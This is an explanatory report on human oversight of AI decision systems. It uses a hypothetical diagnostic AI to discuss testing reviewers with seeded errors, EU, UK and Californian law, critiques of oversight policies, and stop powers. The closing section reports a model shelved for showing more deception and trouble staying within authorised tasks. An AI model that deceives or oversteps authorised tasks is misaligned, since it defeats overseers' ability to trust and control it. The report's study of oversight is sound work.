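A plausible minimum review time is the shortest time in which someone could read the essential evidence. If opening the record and reading the history takes three minutes, a one-minute review can't have been substantive. The hospital should count the reviews below the minimum instead of averaging review times, because a few long reviews can raise the average even when many are too short. A long review doesn't show that the doctor examined the evidence, since the doctor may have been away for part of that time.

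Approvals without edits are harder to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that physicians left 15% of AI-drafted notes entirely unedited, which might mean that those drafts were good or that the physicians didn't check them carefully. The differences between physicians are more informative. On average, one changed 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. Specialties explain some of that range, but a manager who saw such a gap between two doctors with similar patients would have reason to send both of them seeds.

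#### A second reading

Two readers can agree for bad reasons. If each approves 98% of diagnoses at random, they will agree 96% of the time, so the hospital should look at the errors each one finds.

Suppose a second doctor reviews 200 of the routed cases without knowing the first doctor's verdicts and finds 24 errors, of which the first doctor had caught 18. That suggests the first doctor catches 18/24, or 75%, of errors. If the first doctor also found 24 in total, the cases contain an estimated 24 × 24 / 18 = 32 errors. This method uses real errors instead of seeded ones, but it takes 40 hours of review, plus time to confirm the errors. It also assumes that the doctors miss errors independently. If the cases contained ten more errors that neither doctor could recognise, these counts would be the same, but the first doctor's true detection rate would be 57%.

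#### Outcomes

Patients' later illnesses can reveal errors that every reviewer missed, but this evidence takes the longest to arrive. A fall in reported harm may also mean only that fewer people are reporting it, so the hospital should contact a random sample of patients instead of waiting for complaints.

### Checklists or tests

To check whether a company's oversight works, a regulator could inspect the company's paperwork or test its reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) sets out this choice for the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

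An auditor might use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, has learned about automation bias and has a stop button. The checklist can show without an experiment that something necessary is missing, such as the stop button. But a company could meet every condition with reviewers who catch nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 study in which Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them.

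In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect and correct bad outputs. This can establish what share of errors those people caught under those conditions. Langer and colleagues point out that such tests require money and expertise, that results may not apply to another workplace, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests after the system or the staff change.

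Even a good test may not settle whether a company complies. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", which makes it hard to set a threshold for effective oversight. A regulator that uses a checklist doesn't have to decide whether, say, 75% is a pass. It can also apply the same list to thousands of companies, including small ones that can't afford a study, and can easily prove that a company failed an item. These are understandable reasons to prefer the weaker method, but Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always justify its choice afterwards.

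Recent guidance still tends to use checklists. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's oversight article into questions, such as whether more than one person oversees each case. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists a log of overrides and a manageable caseload among the ways to meet its expectations. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which someone deliberately gives reviewers misleading information, but only as an option to consider.

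Langer and colleagues suggest using a test where a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. A regulator could instead add the test to the checklist and require each company to report its detection rate, the number of seeds and who chose them. The regulator would still need to inspect some of the seeds, because a company that writes its own can make them easy to detect.

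#### Testing oversight before approval

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the assessment a high-risk system must pass before going on sale should include randomised trials of human oversight. It argued that if a trial showed people could not prevent the system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. In the author's own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The oversight provision in the final Act does not require randomised trials.

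The proposal would put the burden of proof on the vendor, and it would catch systems that nobody can oversee. But reviewers in a trial know that researchers are watching them, and they probably have more time than in a busy hospital. A vendor's trial can't show that the hospital group's five doctors will catch errors at the end of a long shift, or after the next update. The trial would still be a sensible condition for approval, as long as each hospital continued to plant seeds afterwards.

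### Errors nobody can seed

A detection rate measured with planted errors covers only the kinds of error that somebody has already recognised. If DocBot regularly mistakes the side effects of a new drug for anxiety, and no doctor yet knows that the drug has those effects, nobody will think to plant that mistake. The gap is larger for AI agents, which can combine actions in so many ways that, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list every possible failure in advance.

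*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-assistance programme, shows the limit of reviewing only the cases an AI flags. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, it missed other kinds. With people reviewing only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors, compared with 27 when people also reviewed some ordinary unflagged cases.

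The hospital can also use random samples, patients' outcomes, and complaints to look for unknown kinds of error. It can then count how many of the errors it finds are of kinds missing from its seeds. Suppose that six of the last 20 serious errors found were of kinds that nobody had planted. If that proportion is typical, the kinds in the seeds account for 70% of errors. If doctors caught 75% of those and none of the rest, they would catch only about 53% overall. The hospital should add each new kind to its seeds, but it can never know that the list is complete.

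### After a bad result

If the detection rate is too low, the hospital should find out why before retraining anyone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests comparing what reviewers catch under a normal workload with what they or others find given enough time and resources. A few further checks can separate the other likely causes.

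| What the hospital finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Doctors catch far more errors when they have enough time | Reduce the volume, or add reviewers |
| The evidence of the error wasn't on the doctors' screen | Change what they see |
| Doctors miss one kind of error that specialists catch | Route those cases to specialists |
| One doctor does much worse than colleagues over many seeds | Retrain that doctor, then test again with new seeds |
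| Nobody catches the error, even with time and evidence | Stop using the system for those cases unless another check works |

People can catch more errors when they have less to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that when reviewers tire, safety is highest if software sends them only some of an agent's actions. If a system already produces more than people can review, Reid and colleagues recommend slowing it down, pausing its less important work or adding reviewers.

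Retraining is the easiest response to a low score, but often the wrong one. It can't help when the review screen doesn't show the error, a problem that Burugupalli and colleagues describe. A low score can also happen by chance. A doctor who catches 75% of errors in the long run has about a 5% chance of catching six or fewer out of 12. If five doctors each take such a test every three months, about one score a year will be that low by chance.

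Restricting the system is the most disruptive response, so the hospital should decide in advance what result would require it. The ICO suggests agreeing on a fallback, such as returning to manual decisions, and on how long it would last while developers fix the problem. The hospital also has to deal with diagnoses its doctors have already approved. If the doctors caught only 30% of seeded errors in heart cases, their earlier approval of a heart diagnosis is weak evidence that it was right, and the hospital should reopen the most dangerous of those cases first.

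## Responsibility, legal duties and the power to stop a system

If tests show that a hospital's doctors catch only 30% of DocBot's errors in heart cases, someone has to restrict the system or stop it. Who must do this, and who is responsible for harm already done to patients, depends partly on the law and partly on how the hospital assigns authority. Several laws require human oversight, or apply different rules to a decision if a person took part in it. None of the laws described here requires that person to be more accurate than the system.

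### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems include many hiring tools and medical devices, so DocBot would probably count as high-risk.

Article 14 is mostly about design. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to:

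- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Laws rarely mention a specific psychological bias, as the provision on automation bias does, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. Doctors who have learned to evaluate AI critically can still follow its wrong advice, as the trial in Pakistan showed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act gives this duty to the provider, although many causes of automation bias are outside the provider's control. For example, DocBot's vendor can put a warning on the screen but can't control how many patients the hospital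 has each doctor see.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the hospital's own duties as a deployer. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", support them, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator without undue delay. This duty falls on the hospital, so a doctor who suspects a fault needs a way to reach someone who can suspend DocBot.

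A deployer must also keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months could be too short for DocBot, because if a fault goes unnoticed for a year, a hospital that keeps logs for only the minimum period will have lost half the records it needs to find the affected patients.

#### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, must comply from December 2, 2027. Those that are high-risk because they fall under product safety law, such as many medical devices, must comply from August 2, 2028.

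According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), hiring tools already on the market before their deadline are exempt from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Vendors therefore have a reason to sell early and then avoid large changes, even ones that would fix errors. Orrick also reports that problems with technical standards contributed to the delay. Such standards could eventually define "effectively" more precisely, for example by requiring an empirical test of whether overseers catch errors.

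### Decisions based solely on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data face stricter rules and generally need explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

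A case about a refused loan made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender a negative assessment of the applicant, a woman identified as OQ. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets a loan. The German court had found that a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might get no explanation of the score. The agency would not have to explain it because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain a score that it hadn't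 calculated. The CJEU also described Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects.

The judgment concerned two separate companies, and it doesn't establish how much review is enough inside one hospital. But it suggests that a doctor's signature may count for little if the result almost always follows DocBot's output. Even careful doctors will almost always agree with a very accurate system, so the hospital would need other evidence that its doctors do more than confirm the output, such as the share of errors planted as a test that they catch.

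*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten its rules on automated decision-making. The new rules took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

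The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what would count as meaningful human involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, and should have both the ability to influence that outcome and the authority to change it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations, and take account of the data behind the decision. This has to happen for every decision before the organisation applies it, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. The guidance is due to inform a statutory code, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on September 30, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026)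 announced.

The ICO has already compared this test with what employers do. Most of the employers it spoke to believed that their hiring software only supported decisions, because a manager chose which candidates advanced. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager's training says to review everyone, but the manager concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same vacancy can therefore produce both solely automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human involvement. The firm is also least likely to discover errors in the decisions that the manager barely reviewed.

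Under the draft guidance, ad hoc spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If a hospital group routes 500 of DocBot's 10,000 monthly diagnoses to doctors, the other 9,500 are solely automated. Those with significant effects need the legal safeguards, including a way for patients to contest them. Since they use health data, the group would also need explicit consent or a basis in substantial public interest. Reviewing all the diagnoses a day after treatment would not help, because the review has to come before treatment. The Swedish breast-screening design would be less likely to fail this test, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

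### Is review by a less accurate doctor meaningful?

Suppose a doctor reads all of DocBot's diagnoses, understands the system's limits, and has full authority to change the result, but is less accurate than DocBot. The British criteria cover the doctor's power, training and attention, but not whether the doctor is more accurate than the system. Article 26 requires the competence necessary for oversight, which need not mean being a better diagnostician. The review would therefore probably count as meaningful in law.

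The EDPS uses a different definition in its briefing, which it says is not a legal interpretation. There, oversight is meaningful if active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that standard, a doctor whose overrides lower accuracy would fail. The two standards give different answers for several of the arrangements in this report:

| Arrangement | Meaningful under the draft British test? | Effect on accuracy |
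|---|---|---|
| A doctor reads every diagnosis, correcting 25% of errors and spoiling 5% of correct results | Probably | Falls from 90% to 88% |
| A doctor approves every diagnosis unread | No | None |
| Doctors review 500 routed diagnoses out of 10,000 before treatment | Only for those 500 | 39 more correct diagnoses |
| A safety officer watches for drift but reviews no individual cases | No | Can shorten the time a fault lasts |

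A hospital that wants to stay outside the rules on automated decisions therefore has a reason to choose the first arrangement, even though that makes its diagnoses worse. It could instead accept that most diagnoses are automated, use routed review and provide the safeguards, but it would then have to meet the stricter conditions for health data.

A court might read the AI Act differently. Under Article 14, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks, and a hospital that knows its doctors are adding errors could struggle to argue that its oversight is effective. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed that people should not interfere with a system if this would increase the risks or worsen its performance. The final article omits that exception, so a hospital that wants to limit overrides has little direct support in the Act. Requiring a second doctor to agree to each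 override would probably be easier to defend than removing the override, because people could still reverse any output.

### Reviewing only the refusals

California has a narrower rule for health insurance. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, an AI system may not deny, delay or modify care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

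The law doesn't require a doctor to confirm approvals, which saves a lot of time. If an insurer's system recommends refusing 800 of 10,000 requests and a proper review takes 12 minutes, reviewing only the refusals takes 160 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for everything. A doctor who sees only proposed refusals also can't turn a correct approval into a refusal. If the doctor is less accurate than the system, the errors they add will be unnecessary approvals, which cost the insurer money but don't deprive a patient of care.

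The law does not specify how long a review must take. A doctor who signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files, as former Cigna doctors described, could not have considered each patient's history. To prove this, a regulator would need records of which files the doctor opened and for how long.

### AI-written news and the missing label

The AI Act also gives organisations a reason to have people review AI-generated text. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required organisations to label such text when they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. They don't have to label it if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

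In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, a review by another AI system, or an editor's quick approval isn't enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher must also make public who is responsible and how to contact them.

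This is close to what substantive review means in this report, and it is more specific than Article 14. But the exemption gives publishers a reason to report more review than they carry out. Suppose a news site publishes 200 AI-written articles a day, and checking each one takes 15 minutes. The site can either spend 50 hours a day on checking or label the articles. If labels put readers off, it could instead glance at each article and leave the label out. An unlabelled article would look the same to readers whether an editor had spent 15 minutes or five seconds checking it.

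Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that organisations that sign the EU's voluntary code also commit to having policies for human review. The guidelines state that an editorial policy is not enough by itself, so a regulator would still have to establish what the editor did with a particular article. The time the editor spent and the corrections they made would be better evidence than an approval.

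### Green's critique

Green's study of 41 government oversight policies, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that such policies can do harm as well as fail. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Research suggests that people mostly can't. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and judge the accuracy of predictions poorly.
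3. The policies therefore provide much less protection than they promise.
4. The promise still makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because the human overseer appears to deal with the objections.
5. When something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can point to the overseer and avoid answering for the algorithm itself.

Good evidence supports the second step for people who oversee a more accurate system, but there are exceptions. In three of the seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, doctors' final decisions were better than both their unaided decisions and the AI's.

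Evidence for the fourth step is more limited. Aoki's 2021 research suggests that people initially trust an AI system more when told that a human is in the loop. This supports the claim that oversight reassures the public, but not the claim that agencies buy worse systems because of it. Johannes Walter, a researcher at Germany's ZEW institute, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

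The argument also changes when the system is better than its overseers. Green was largely concerned with algorithms that governments perhaps shouldn't use at all, such as ones that help decide who stays in jail before trial. But the hospital may have good reasons to use DocBot, and the oversight rule may reassure patients about a review that makes their diagnoses slightly worse. The reassurance is still false, but the remedy would be to change the review instead of abandoning DocBot.

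Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review those justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For a public hospital, this would mean publishing the results of shadow operation and the doctors' detection rate before DocBot affected anyone's care.

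### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the human operator closest to it, who may have had little control over what happened. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

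One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room indicated that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. The operators cut back the emergency cooling and made the accident worse, but the display had misled them. The captain of the *John S. McCain*, who faced a homicide charge after a collision involving a confusing navigation system, was in a similar position.

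Some cases are harder to judge. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause, but also faulted the company for supervising its drivers poorly and having no adequate way to deal with their complacency about automation. The driver could have watched the road, but Uber had relied on one person to monitor a car that usually drove itself, which people do badly.

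A hospital can use its own measurements to avoid unfair blame. Under the routing rule described earlier, the group's five doctors see 80 errors a month and catch 60. They miss the other 20, or four per doctor, so an average doctor in the group will approve about 48 wrong diagnoses a year. One of these may eventually kill someone. If the doctor spent the normal amount of time on the case and most colleagues would have missed the same error, disciplining that doctor won't prevent the next missed error. If the doctor approved the diagnosis in five seconds when 12 minutes were available, blame is easier to justify.

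Blame should also depend on what the reviewer certified by signing. A doctor who certified that a diagnosis fitted the facts in the record should be held responsible for overlooking a recorded fact, but not for missing an allergy that nobody had entered.

### Replies to Green and Elish

Laux accepts that overseers often lack competence or have bad incentives, and thinks institutions should plan for this. His approach, which he calls institutionalised distrust, borrows from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a government partly because it has elections, courts and limited terms in case officials fail. Laux proposes that overseers should similarly, among other things, justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively and answer to courts. At the hospital, a doctor would give a reason for each override, a second doctor would have to agree, and both would need to pass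 a test on seeded errors to stay in the role.

Laux and Green both want institutions to do what individuals can't, but Laux focuses more on the overseers and the rules around them, while Green would often stop at the earlier question of whether to use the system. Laux designed the principles mainly for public bodies, so they may be harder to apply to a private firm, which may have no equivalent of an electorate or a parliament.

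Another reply is that a duty to review has value even if the reviewer catches few errors, because it produces records, slows the process down, and gives the affected person someone to appeal to. *Better together*, a legal analysis of the AI Act, reports claims in the literature that oversight can make a natural person accountable where the AI system itself can't be liable, and can bring empathy and individual circumstances into a decision. But it concludes that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

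The Cigna case supports the point about records. Because doctors had to sign the refusals, Cigna had records from which reporters could work out how little time each one took. If software alone had refused the claims, there would have been no such figure. But the records did not protect the patients at the time, and they would have revealed much less if they had contained signatures without times.

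Delay can also help. A benefits claimant who has two weeks to respond before losing a payment can correct a wrong address or supply a missing payslip. But a patient with a blood clot needs treatment within hours. A right of appeal mostly helps people who use it, and Cigna expected few patients to do so. These benefits justify some review, but they don't require a doctor to be able to change every diagnosis. Logs, a waiting period where it is safe, and an appeal on request would provide most of the benefits without routine overrides.

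### Who can stop DocBot?

The law requires the hospital to suspend a dangerous system, but leaves it to decide who inside the hospital may do so. If the manager who bought DocBot also decides whether it is safe, that manager will have to admit an expensive mistake in order to stop it. The hospital can separate the powers:

| Power | Who might hold it | Who shouldn't hold it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approve deployment | The medical director, after seeing the trial results | The manager whose savings depend on DocBot |
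| Start an investigation | Any reviewer or safety officer | The vendor |
| Pause the system | The senior doctor on duty | The project team |
| Restart it | A patient-safety committee, with evidence that the fault is gone | Whoever is under pressure to clear the queue |

Pausing the system requires stronger evidence than starting an investigation. The hospital with 1,000 patients a month sees about 33 a day. DocBot diagnoses about 30 of them correctly when it works normally and 20 when it has the fault described earlier. Doctors alone would get about 27 right. If an investigation takes one day, pausing DocBot while it runs raises the expected number of correct diagnoses only if the chance of a fault is more than one in three. An investigation is worth starting on much weaker evidence. A fault that goes unnoticed for a month results in 300 fewer correct diagnoses, so even a 2% chance of one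 means an average loss of six.

That calculation counts all errors equally. If the suspected fault would send heart-attack patients home, the duty doctor should pause DocBot for those cases on much weaker evidence, and could leave it running for skin rashes. Agreeing on such triggers beforehand saves the doctor from having to argue with the project manager at night.

A stop must also leave things in a safe state, as Article 14 requires. Pausing DocBot is fairly simple if there are enough doctors to take back its patients. But if an AI agent is switching a patient from one blood thinner to another, and someone stops it after it has cancelled the old drug but before it has ordered the new one, the patient is left with neither. The stop procedure therefore needs to finish or reverse any half-completed action, and staff should practise using it.

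Reviewers also need some protection from the people whose work they check. Debby Day says she was told to speed up or risk losing her job at Cigna, which shows what can happen when the same managers set the pace and judge the reviewer. If DocBot's reviewers work for its project manager, who has promised to treat 20% more patients, each rejected diagnosis makes that promise harder to keep. The reviewers could report to the head of patient safety instead. Clinical trials often go further and use an independent data monitoring committee, which reviews results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. The sponsor usually makes the final decision, but would have to explain ignoring the recommendation.

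### Stopping powers at AI companies

AI companies face similar questions about their own models, and competitive pressure makes every delay expensive. A company typically sets its own standard, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model passes.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which look for behaviour the developers did not intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

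This is good evidence that an internal check can block a release, since giving up a planned product is costly. It is weaker evidence that the check is independent. OpenAI both set the standard and decided that the model had failed it, so it could have lowered the standard instead. In 2024 it gave a committee of its board the power to delay releases, which makes the decision somewhat more independent of the staff who want to launch. But one refusal can't show how often the check works, and outsiders are more likely to hear about a shelved model than about one that passed a test it should have failed.

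On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. One likely reason is that much of the research that makes models more capable continues when a training run stops. The estimate leaves out any benefit from better security or alignment work during the delay. A hospital that pauses DocBot can make the same mistake by counting the days it was off instead of the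 errors the pause prevented.

The pause shows that Anthropic's leadership can stop a major project without waiting for an accident, but not that anyone else could have made them stop. The chief executive announced it, and a voluntary pause can end early if a competitor pulls ahead. A safety team with the power to impose a pause against the chief executive's wishes would be a stronger check.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, provides an outside check. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated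 the acceleration. METR depends on Anthropic for access, so its willingness to contradict the company publicly shows some independence.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Publishing the details might indeed add to the risk, but without them readers can't check whether METR's estimate follows from the evidence. Five days later, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR also had no power to stop anything. A government body with access to the unredacted evidence could check METR's conclusion without giving competitors the details, and a regulator with the power to suspend a project could act on that conclusion.
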